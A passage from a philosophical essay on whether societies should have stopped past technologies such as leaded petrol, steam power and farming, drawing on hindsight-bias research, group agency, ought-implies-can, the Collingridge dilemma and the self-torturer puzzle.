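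Consistency of this kind is one of six tests that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Someone who claims that a ban on leaded petrol would have protected children should specify what changes and what results. The assumptions that connect the two must be consistent with each other and with the ban. The story should also change as little known history as possible. For example, a committee that reaches a different conclusion in 1926 is a smaller change than an American public that never wants cars.

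Tetlock and Belkin also ask whether the story fits well-established theories and statistical patterns. It is well established that lead harms children's brains, and surveys in several countries found less lead in people's blood as leaded petrol disappeared. Their remaining test is whether further predictions from the same assumptions hold elsewhere. If removing lead from petrol protects children, countries that removed it earlier should have seen earlier improvements. The effect on health is therefore one of the firmer parts of the story, but it is much harder to test whether American oil companies would have got a ban repealed within a few years.

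Sometimes there may be no definite answer to what would have happened. Perhaps a neighbouring country would have built the banned engine in half of the closest worlds and not in the others. On Lewis's theory, it is then false that the neighbour would have built it and also false that it wouldn't have, although it might have. This is a problem for anyone who judges an act by comparing its actual consequences with those its alternatives would have had. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Alan Hajek calls the foundations of that view "highly dubious" and thinks the problems soon spread to other moral theories. One remedy he considers is to state the consequences as probabilities. We may then be able to say that the ban would have had about a 50% chance of keeping the engine out of the region, even though we can't say that it would have kept it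 out. A sensible claim that people should have stopped a technology will often have to take this form.

### Was the danger obvious?

After a disaster, people often say that anyone could have seen it coming. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, investigates how far to trust such judgements. In the first experiment, students at two Israeli universities read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence saying which outcome had happened, but each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

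Among the English-speaking students, those who hadn't heard an outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average, while those who believed that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, which gave him 24 comparisons. Students rated an outcome as more likely after hearing it in all 24, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. This roughly doubled the odds, with the largest increases for unlikely outcomes.

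The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of this at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won, 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 if they hadn't heard an outcome.

Fischhoff accepted that people can legitimately learn from an outcome. If experts thought a technology was equally likely to carry a 1% or a 5% risk of disaster, and disaster followed, they should then think 5% five times as likely as 1%. But before the disaster they had reason to put the risk at 3%, the average of the two, and anyone judging their decision on the evidence they had should use that figure.

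People find it hard to go back to the earlier figure. In the second experiment, 80 students heard an outcome and had to answer as if they hadn't. They still rated it 9.2 points higher on average than students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, students also attributed their own hindsight to others. The 94 students guessed how other students, who had not heard the outcome, had answered, and those who had heard an outcome themselves guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't.

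Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful one by Chen and colleagues (2021), who repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024), but its result is worded so similarly to Seda and colleagues' that it may come from the same data.

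Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias both when they compared different people and when the same people gave estimates before and after learning the outcome. The type of judgement may matter too. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew it. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes, now think that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

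So people don't always exaggerate how obvious a danger was, but they can't rely on their own sense that it was obvious. Even a modest bias could matter in a close case. If the evidence supported a 3% risk of disaster in the earlier example, going ahead had an expected value of 3.7. Someone whose hindsight doubled the odds would think the risk had looked like nearly 6%, above the break-even point, and would wrongly conclude that people should have stopped.

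Hindsight can also make past risks look smaller than they were. Fischhoff points out that getting through the 1960s without a nuclear war shows only that the chance of one was not 100%. People who took a 10% risk of disaster and escaped it may never discover that they made a mistake.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, finds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. For a technology, that means reading what informed people wrote before anyone knew the result. For example, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925, without the benefit of hindsight, that lead poisoning from petrol would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed.

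A warning that came true still needs to be compared with those that didn't. If experts had warned against forty technologies and two had proved disastrous, a warning by itself would imply a risk of only 5%. Officials in 1926 had more evidence than Henderson's warning. They knew that lead was a poison, that workers had died making the additive and that a substitute existed. Their committee had found no clear harm to drivers, but leaded petrol had been on sale for only three years. They therefore already had a strong case for keeping it off the market until researchers knew more, without having to foresee how much damage it would do.

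### Judgements that are easy to mistake for this one

People may say "we should have stopped it" when they mean that someone should have *tried*. Suppose campaigners have a 20% chance of getting a technology banned, and its expected value is −11 without a ban and 0 with one. Trying raises the expected value to −8.8, so it is worth doing if the campaign's own downsides amount to less than 2.2. Now suppose the responsible minister had privately decided never to agree to a ban, and nobody else could impose one. The campaigners could not have stopped the technology, so it is false that they should have. But they had no way of knowing about the minister, so given their evidence they should have tried, even though the effort would have been wasted.

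"It would have been better had it not happened" can be true even if nobody had a choice, as with an earthquake. None of the villagers who took up farming in the earlier example could have foreseen what it would lead to. Even if nobody was ever in a position to stop the spread of farming, history might have gone better without it, though whether people shaped by farming can judge that is a separate question. Conversely, if people take a 10% risk of disaster and all goes well, they should have stopped given the evidence they had, even though stopping would not have turned out better.

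Blame depends partly on what people believed and intended. Someone who takes another person's coat from a cloakroom, reasonably thinking it is his own, does something wrong given the facts but isn't to blame. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses this example to show that the fact-relative view isn't absurd. Similarly, a government may be blameless for not stopping a technology that, given the facts, it should have stopped.

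Someone can also be to blame when the government was right not to stop the technology. Suppose a company's tests show a 10% chance of disaster, but it gives the regulator forged results that show 1%. The regulator makes every reasonable check and approves the product, which turns out to be safe. Approval was right on the evidence the regulator had, and it was also the best choice given that the product was safe. The company is still to blame because it lied about the risk, which it had good reason to think was ten times what it reported.

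## Who could have stopped it?

When people say "we should have stopped it" about farming or steam power, the only "we" large enough is often the whole of humanity. But humanity has no way of taking decisions, so it is unclear how it could have stopped anything. Wringe (2010), in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, discusses this worry as it applies to duties that fall on the whole world. For technology, the argument runs roughly like this:

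1. If someone should have done something, they could have done it.
2. Only an agent can do things.
3. Humanity is not an agent.
4. So it is never true that humanity should have stopped a technology.

The objection doesn't apply to judgements about particular governments and companies. But if it is sound, it also casts doubt on some familiar claims in ethics. Lawford-Smith notes that Martha Nussbaum thinks humanity must provide everyone with certain capabilities, and that Peter Singer and Garrett Cullity place the main duty to address poverty on the affluent as a group.

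### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Most moral philosophers accept that a person ought to do something only if they can do it, a principle they usually trace to Kant. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley, 2024) reviews the arguments. In R. M. Hare's example, a gale is driving him onto the French shore. He has no choice about landing in France, so it makes no sense for him to ask whether he ought to. In David Copp's example, sharks would stop a woman from reaching a drowning man, which seems enough to show that she isn't required to save him.

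On the other side, a student might tell her professor at 8:57 that she has no obligation to hand in a paper by 9:00, because she went to the cinema the night before instead of writing it. This excuse seems too easy even to Peter Vranas, who invented a similar dialogue and accepts the principle. Richard Feldman says that parents ought to take care of their children even if they are incapable of it.

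Bradley thinks people disagree about whether "ought" implies "can" because they use "ought" for different purposes. If they use it to describe an ideal, a student ought to hand in her paper even if she has been in a coma for a month. If they use it to give advice, "ought" implies "can", since there is no point in advising her to do the impossible. If they use it to blame her, it implies "can" unless the inability is her own fault.

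"Humanity should have stopped farming" might therefore be true as a statement of an ideal, but then it means little more than that history would have gone better without farming. It fails as advice because nobody could have followed it. It can express blame only if someone was at fault for humanity's inability to act.

### What ordinary people think

Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments to see whether ordinary people accept the principle. In the first, 80 people read that Walter had promised to collect Brown from the airport but couldn't, because of either a car accident or clinical depression. They chose one of four statements about whether Walter was obligated to go and whether he was able to. Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose "obligated but not able", as did 88% of those who read about the depression.

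Another of their experiments is closer to humanity's case. A girl is drowning in a pond, and the only bystander can't save her because "no human could" swim fast enough. Even so, 95% of participants said that he ought to save her but was unable to. But when participants had to say whether Walter was blameworthy after his accident, 97% said that he was unable to go and not to blame.

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that participants were merely summarising a story in which Walter first has an obligation and then loses the ability to fulfil it. When they used the original wording for the accident, 88% chose "obligated but not able", which was similar to the earlier result. But when the statements said that Walter was obligated "even if" he was unable to go, or not obligated "because" he was unable to, only 5% said he was obligated. In a second study,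 23 of 31 people who had chosen "obligated but not able" said they did not mean that Walter still had the obligation after the accident.

*Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) compared being unable to keep a promise through no fault of one's own with deliberately making oneself unable to keep it. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, he leaves on time but his car breaks down. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants judged whether, at 11:45, Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. After the breakdown, 68% denied that he ought to, but 60% agreed that he ought to when he had stayed at home on purpose.

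In their second experiment, which used only a breakdown, people's answers about what Adams ought to do correlated with how much they blamed him but not with whether they thought he could keep his promise. The third experiment showed a similar pattern for moral obligations, but not for what someone ought to do to satisfy his own desires. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) argue from such results that "ought" does not imply "can" through the meanings of the words alone.

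Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment using only participants who accepted that the character was unable to act. Among them, judgements about obligation correlated with judgements about ability (0.32) as well as with blame (0.40). Cohen also defends the principle in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, citing a follow-up by Michael Hannon in which 70% of participants agreed that Adams, who had stayed at home, still ought to meet Brown. But when Hannon offered more precise statements, 58% of those who had agreed chose one saying that Adams ought to *have* met Brown, because he should have left earlier.

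No survey can settle whether "ought" implies "can". But most of Hannon's group preferred an answer that is compatible with the principle, since Adams could have left at 11:30, and people make the same kind of judgement about past technologies. A critic of humanity can therefore accept the principle, but needs to show that people could at some earlier time have made themselves able to act together.

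### Which groups can act

Half a dozen strangers may together lift a car off a trapped cyclist, even though none of them could lift it alone and they have no leader or voting rules. So a group can do something without being an agent, unless "agent" covers any group of people who manage to act jointly. Wringe (2020) argues that a common version of the agency objection overlooks statements like "they lifted the car", which are true of people together but not of each person. Schwenkenbecher, in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, also thinks that people in unstructured groups can share a duty, because they can act jointly without forming a collective agent.

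Lifting a car takes only a few seconds, though, and the strangers can all see what to do. People who want to stop a technology have to agree on what to ban, check that everyone complies and respond to cheating, perhaps for decades. An unorganised crowd could hardly do that. The objection still holds if its premise is only that no unorganised group can keep a technology stopped.

According to Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), an agent has goals, has beliefs or something like them about how things are, and can act on those beliefs to achieve its goals. A group can meet these conditions if it is organised with reliable procedures for forming judgements and carrying out decisions. Voting alone may not be enough. Suppose three ministers agree that they should ban an engine only if it is dangerous and a ban would work. One minister accepts both claims, the second accepts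 only that the engine is dangerous, and the third accepts only that a ban would work. A majority then accepts each claim, but a majority also votes against the ban.

| | Is the engine dangerous? | Would a ban work? | Should we ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for a ban and a majority also rejects the ban. The cabinet needs a further rule to avoid contradicting itself. It could vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows from them. It would then ban the engine even though two of its three members oppose a ban. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's judgement on a question need not match what most of its members think.

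On one account, a group is responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and has enough control to choose between them. The British Parliament met these conditions in the age of steam, and so did DuPont when it was making CFCs. The parties to the Montreal Protocol arguably come close on the ozone layer, because they receive scientific assessments, meet regularly and can tighten their own rules. Humanity as a whole meets none of the conditions for technology in general.

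For many transitions, then, "we" should refer to a smaller body that could have acted. A company might object that stopping would have ruined it. Collins argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* that obligations are never too demanding for collective agents such as states and businesses. She denies, for example, that an obligation is too demanding just because meeting it would frustrate the group's deepest permissible preferences. If she is right, a company can still object that it was unable to stop, but not that stopping would have been too demanding.

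### A duty to organise

Sometimes no existing body could have stopped a technology. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. In one case, passengers on a train watch one stranger attack another. Together they could easily restrain him, and any reasonable person would see that they should, so Held thinks they may be responsible for failing to. In another, three strangers find a man trapped under a collapsed building. They could free him by working together, but they can't agree how, so they do nothing and he dies. Held doubts that we can blame them for not using a particular method, since the right one wasn't obvious, but she thinks we may be able to blame them for not forming a group that could decide.

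Stephanie Collins develops this idea in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), where she argues that only a group with enough structure can have a duty to act as a group. When no such group exists, individuals can have a duty to take steps towards forming one, in response to the steps others take. Once the group exists and can act, it can have the duty to do so. Gendreau, in *Group Duties* (2020), reviews Collins's later book, which separates organised collectives from coalitions, whose members share a goal but have no joint procedure for making decisions, and from mere combinations of people. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that real groups don't always fit neatly into these three types.

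On Collins's account, "we should have stopped it" often needs to be changed to "we should have built the means to stop it". American officials in 1925 had to decide about leaded petrol after it was already on sale. Perhaps the better criticism is that their predecessors had given no federal agency the power to demand tests of a new fuel before it went on sale. That criticism can be directed at Congress, which was able to create such an agency.

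Wringe disagrees with Collins about who bears the original duty, but his view also gives individuals something they can do. He thinks humanity can have obligations even though it isn't an agent, because an obligation can belong to one party and be addressed to another. Humanity has the obligation, but individuals must respond to it. In *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions*, he argues that such obligations give people duties to support certain kinds of institution.

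A duty to organise must also be possible to fulfil. The strangers at the collapsed building can organise because they are within earshot of each other, but the first farmers lived on several continents, mostly unaware of one another, and had no way to form a body that covered them all. They also had no reason to try, since they couldn't foresee where farming would lead. Saying they should have "built the means to stop it" therefore has the same problem as saying they should have "stopped it".

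Even people who could have built an institution to control technology may have had good reason not to. Suppose it would cost 5 units to build, there is a 10% chance that a technology will come along that does 200 units of harm, and the institution would have a 30% chance of stopping it. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 × 200 = 6, slightly more than the cost. If there is also a 5% chance that the institution would wrongly block a technology worth 40, the expected benefit falls by 2 to 4, and it is no longer worth building. Anyone who says that past governments should have created such an institution therefore has to consider what else it might have done.

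### "Someone else would have done it"

When several developers could build the same technology, each may claim that if it had held back, another would have built it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, has offered this excuse for his own work. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would take it if he didn't.

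Glover also discussed people who say their contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one bowl of beans. A week later they return with a guilty conscience, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers again go hungry. Glover concluded that an imperceptible harm still counts, as a fraction of a perceptible one. This rebuts the bandits' excuse, because any bean a bandit left would have stayed in the bowl, but it doesn't rebut the excuse of a scientist whose refusal would have changed nothing.

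Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each run a company that can build a new machine. The first machine built does 100 units of harm to the public, and later machines add none. Each company that builds one earns 5. All three build one, and each would have done so whatever the others did.

| Companies that hold back | Harm to the public | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15 |
| One | 100 | 10 |
| Two | 100 | 5 |
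| All three | 0 | 0 |

If Ada alone had held back, she would have lost 5 in profit and the public would have suffered just as much harm. The same is true of Ben and Cleo. But if all three had held back, they would have prevented 100 units of harm by giving up a profit of 15, so together they should have stopped.

Derek Parfit considered cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act that makes no difference by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Here the group is Ada, Ben and Cleo, but not a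 fourth company that lacked the skill to build the machine.

It is less clear what Ada should have done alone. If she was certain that the others would go ahead, holding back would have helped nobody, although some people think she should still refuse to take part in the harm. But she could rarely be so certain. Suppose she thinks Ben and Cleo each have an independent 70% chance of going ahead without her. The chance that both would hold back is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so her restraint would prevent 9 units of harm on average, for a loss of 5. If each rival's chance were 80%, it would prevent only 4. The excuse that someone else would have done it anyway works only if she has good evidence that at least one rival almost certainly would have.

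Ada could also have offered to hold back if the other two did, and to let inspectors confirm it. She would have lost very little by offering, even if they refused. If they accepted, she could still gain 5 by breaking the agreement, but doing so would cause 100 units of harm to the public. She would therefore keep it if she cared about a unit of public harm more than a twentieth as much as a unit of her own profit. If all three cared less than that, they would be in the same kind of race as the two kingdoms with steel furnaces, and would need penalties as well.

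So each of them should at least have made the offer, which is a small-scale version of Collins's duty to organise. If Ada made it sincerely and Ben turned it down, she has a good answer to the charge that she should have stopped the machine. Ben doesn't, even though someone else would have built it without him too.

### Promises that people would break

An agreement to stop a technology does little good if someone would later abandon it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a one-person version of this problem in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. If he accepts, he will be able to write the review, but he will keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, the editor will find a less qualified reviewer. The values below are illustrative.

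| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, and someone else writes it | 6 |
| Accepts and never writes it | 0 |

Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he should decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted. They also say he ought to accept *and* write the review, so on their view it doesn't follow from his being obliged to do both together that he ought to accept.

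Actualism seems to let people escape duties through their own faults, since a lazier professor would have a duty to review fewer books. But an editor who relies on the possibilist's answer ends up with no review. If the professor has some way to make himself finish, such as paying a deposit that he loses if he misses the deadline, the two sides can agree that he should accept the review and pay the deposit.

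Suppose a lasting American ban on leaded petrol in 1926 would have been worth 10, and strict limits on lead worth 6. A ban that Congress repealed after three years would have been worth 0, because the repeal would have discredited any further regulation. If Congress would have repealed the ban, an actualist says that Congress should have chosen the limits. A possibilist says that it should have passed the ban, because it could also have kept the ban.

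Actualists and possibilists agree when the likely failure is somebody else's. If the United States had considered a treaty that another country was going to break, both camps would say it had to take this into account, since it could not control the other country's choices. But if "we" means both countries, the cheating is part of what "we" would do. The two countries could have made the treaty and kept it, and a possibilist would say they should have. People who disagree about whether "we" should have agreed to stop a technology may agree about everything that would have happened, and differ only over whether "we" includes the likely cheats.

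Time can divide an agent in a similar way. On List and Pettit's account, Congress can remain the same agent as its members change, so if it repealed the ban in 1929, the failure would be its own. The individual legislators of 1926 would see the repeal as someone else's failure, because they could not bind their successors. They therefore had reason to choose a measure that would last, even though a later critic could fairly say that Congress should have passed the ban and kept it.

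### A history that nobody steered

In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D claim that nobody has yet steered history on the largest scale. People can plan buildings and vaccination campaigns, but forces that no one deliberately chose still mostly shape the long-run course of the world. Some, like legal systems, began as choices and became hard to change. Others, like arms races and markets, emerge from what many people do separately. For example, individual preferences for meat and market forces have together produced factory farms that many people find repugnant. Natural constraints, such as the need for food, also limit what people can do.

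Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D give three reasons why people have not had more control: people understand little about long-run effects, often give them low priority, and struggle to coordinate. They regard these obstacles as matters of degree. People have made serious attempts to shape the world, including the abolition of slavery, the founding of the United Nations and campaigns against climate change. Some have had great success, but Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think the number and competence of supporters and opponents don't explain the results very well. They also think all these efforts had important effects nobody expected.

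Their account is meant to describe history, not to judge it. It doesn't show that nobody was at fault for past transitions, even if nobody controlled their course, because the three obstacles don't excuse everyone equally. Ignorance excuses those who had no reasonable way to find out more, such as the first farmers. Poor coordination excuses people who couldn't have organised, or who tried and failed. Giving the long run little priority explains why people didn't act, but it doesn't excuse those who understood the danger and could have done something about it.

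People can sometimes change part of history even though no one controls all of it. Governments organised to give up CFCs, for example. In cases like that, a government that had refused to join could not have defended itself by pointing out that no one controls history as a whole.

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think that agents who were farsighted, well coordinated and concerned about the long run could eventually decide which new forces to allow. They expect this to happen at some point, perhaps with the help of AI, and probably to be permanent. The result could be very good or very bad, depending on who was in control and what they valued. Either an effective world republic or an immortal dictator might be able to stop a dangerous technology. So humanity's inability to act together has probably let some harmful technologies through, but that doesn't mean people should have accepted just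 any institution that could have stopped them.

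## Was there a last moment to stop it?

Even an institution that could stop a dangerous technology would have to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that there is rarely a good time. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

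A later restatement, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that the knowledge comes late because a new technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only after people have deployed it widely and adapted their economy to it. A government that waits for evidence of harm is therefore partly waiting for the technology to spread.

There may then never be a time when people have both the chance and a reason to stop a technology. Suppose a technology will do 100 units of harm, nearly all of it after year 30, unless someone stops it. The downsides of stopping it include losing its benefits.

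| Year | Harm to expect, on the evidence | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 100 | 150 |

A government that knew all the facts would stop the technology in year 0, 10 or 20, because preventing 100 units of harm is worth more than the cost of stopping it. A government that relied on the evidence would never stop it, because in every year the harm it had reason to expect would be less than the cost. Critics in year 40 could truly say that, given the facts, someone should have stopped it, but they couldn't name a year when the evidence supported doing so.

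The dilemma is common but has exceptions. For example, officials already knew that lead was a poison when leaded petrol went on sale. Evidence can also come late because of who produces it. Collingridge worried about fields that a few experts dominate. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling cite Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. More independent research might have revealed the danger sooner. In the table, if people had learned by year 10 what they learned by year 20, the expected harm would have been 40 and the cost of stopping only 20.

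### Making mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since abandoning them wastes less money. He also wanted societies to have several alternatives available and to keep monitoring technologies after adopting them. In the table, if stopping in year 20 had cost 30 instead of 60, the government would have had good reason to stop then.

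Some signs of an inflexible technology are visible before anyone knows what harm it will do. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He examined nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle for these signs. Such projects may be cheaper to run at a large scale, but correcting them is slow and expensive.

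They can also distort the evidence. Energy planners who fear shortages may build more power stations than people need. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, which seems to confirm the planners' forecast. Collingridge called this a "hedging circle".

Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence more powerful groups. He also held that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Small steps make mistakes easier to correct, but together they can lead to an outcome that the society would never have chosen.

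### A thousand harmless steps

People sometimes defend a past transition by pointing out that no single step in it did any harm. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each step benefited somebody and made nothing noticeably worse.
2. It is reasonable to take a step like that.
3. So there was no step that anyone should have refused.
4. So nobody should have stopped the transition.

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case with the same structure in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, and its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000. The person feels no pain at 0 and unbearable pain at 1,000, but neighbouring settings feel the same.

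In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a version in which the wearer gets $100,000 each time she turns the dial up by one. She can never turn it down. Settings 0 and 1 feel the same to her, so she turns the dial for the money. The same reasoning takes her from 1 to 2, and eventually from 999 to 1,000. By then she has $100 million but is in agony, and she would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

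She prefers each setting to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last. Standard theories of rational choice count such circular preferences as irrational, yet each of hers seems ordinary. Quinn thought most people resemble her. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his observation that one more bite of food won't make us look fatter, though very many will.

One reply is that the steps aren't harmless. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that the wearer first tries the settings in various orders and describes how each feels. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. That is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, so at some point the extra pain should outweigh the extra money.

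This reply works well for many technologies. Suppose each engine in a town is worth 1 unit to its owner, and the smoke from *n* engines does *n*²/1,000 units of harm. The 500th engine adds 0.999 units of harm and the 501st adds 1.001. The town should therefore have stopped at 500, even if nobody could smell the difference.

| Engines | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
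| 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 600 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,440 | −240 |

The best place to stop here is at exactly 500 engines, but stopping a hundred engines earlier or later loses only 10. Allowing 1,200 engines is a serious mistake, and someone can see that without knowing that 500 was the ideal number.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that every case has an exact best stopping point. The wearer may care only about how she feels now, not about how often she would describe a setting in a certain way. They also imagine Barry, who has mild back pain and gets a single offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It would be reasonable for him to accept, whichever setting on the dial matched his present pain. But if the pain began to outweigh the money at one exact setting, a person at that level would have to refuse even a single offer.

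Their other example is smoking. Suppose each cigarette has the same tiny chance of causing cancer. Every decision to smoke is then the same, so standard theory seems to imply that a person should smoke every cigarette or none. Yet it seems sensible to smoke a few and then quit. A society can face the same problem with a technology that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. It may accept that risk for one year but not the 63% risk that builds up over a century.

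### When to turn the dial no further

Quinn answered that the wearer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If she chooses 25, she will prefer 26 when she gets there, because it feels the same and pays more. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that she should still stop, because if she abandons this plan she can expect to continue to 1,000 and regret it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for her to expect that. A rational person knows that setting 1,000 is unacceptable, so she could go on to setting 26 and stop there. She would be $100,000 richer and feel no worse than she had planned, which does not seem irrational.

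They may be right about one person, but Bratman's prediction is more plausible for a series of governments. A town council's decision to raise its limit from 400 engines to 401 is not foolish in itself. But if every later council faces the same pressure from people who want engines, every later limit may be raised too. In that case, the first council has a good reason to keep to 400, even though 400 is no better than 401.

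Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts from what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. Someone writing a book can always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she always does so, she will never finish. Her pattern of decisions is irrational even though no single decision to keep reading is, which they call "top-down irrationality".

The wearer has two such projects, to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. The first permits her to stop turning the dial even when one more turn, considered alone, would be better. The second rules out stopping at 0. She acts rationally if she stops at a setting that satisfies both, and she doesn't have to choose that setting in advance.

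Other philosophers disagree. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson compares the puzzle with the sorites, an ancient paradox about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn the heap into something else, yet the heap eventually disappears if the removals continue. Elson argues that if vague projects merely produce more examples of this paradox, they give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) finds both the planning approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's approach incomplete.

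We can judge past technologies without settling this dispute. Quinn, Bratman, Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the wearer should stop before the end. If they are right, the argument from harmless steps fails. Either a step was worse than it looked, as with the 501st engine, or it can be reasonable to take any one step but not all of them.

### Some time, but no particular time

It can be true that a transition should have been stopped at some time, even if there was no particular time when it should have been stopped. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops. He should stop at one of them, but he doesn't have to stop at the first or the second. If he passes the first six, he has to stop at the seventh.

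Unlike the milk buyer, a society may have no definite last chance. Suppose historians agree that a country could easily have given up the steam engine in year 25 and could not have done so in year 35. They disagree about the years in between because there is no sharp line between a very difficult change and one that nobody would accept. Wherever a historian draws the line, there is a last year in which the country could have stopped, but which year that is depends on where the line is drawn.

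A critic can avoid this problem by naming a period instead of a moment. The claim that "the government should have stopped it between year 10 and year 25" is precise enough to test. It is also fairer, because fifteen years of inaction are harder to justify than a single year.

The criticism also depends on whether people could see that one step would lead to others. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets the earlier settings and expects no more offers. He seems rational each time he turns the dial, even though he ends up in agony. The villagers who took up farming were in much the same position, so they did nothing wrong on the evidence they had. But a modern government that has annual figures for emissions or traffic can see the trend.

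If ten governments hold office in turn, each can say that it took only a small step and left the next one free to stop. This defence is good for the first government and poor for the last, though there may be no exact point at which it fails. Later governments also inherit a harder task. The self-torturer is in trouble only because she can't turn the dial down. If she could go back a setting by returning $100,000, she would suffer only briefly after going too far, instead of for the rest of her life.

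### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 two papers explained why an irreversible choice calls for extra caution when its results are uncertain. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. People who develop it may be unable to restore it, while preserving it leaves them free to develop it later. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Economists use the term "option value" for what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known.

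Suppose a new technology has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −8, and nobody can give it up after adopting it. The expected value of going ahead now is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8. The government could wait a year, which reduces the value by 1 but reveals whether the technology is good or bad. It would then go ahead only if the technology was good, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

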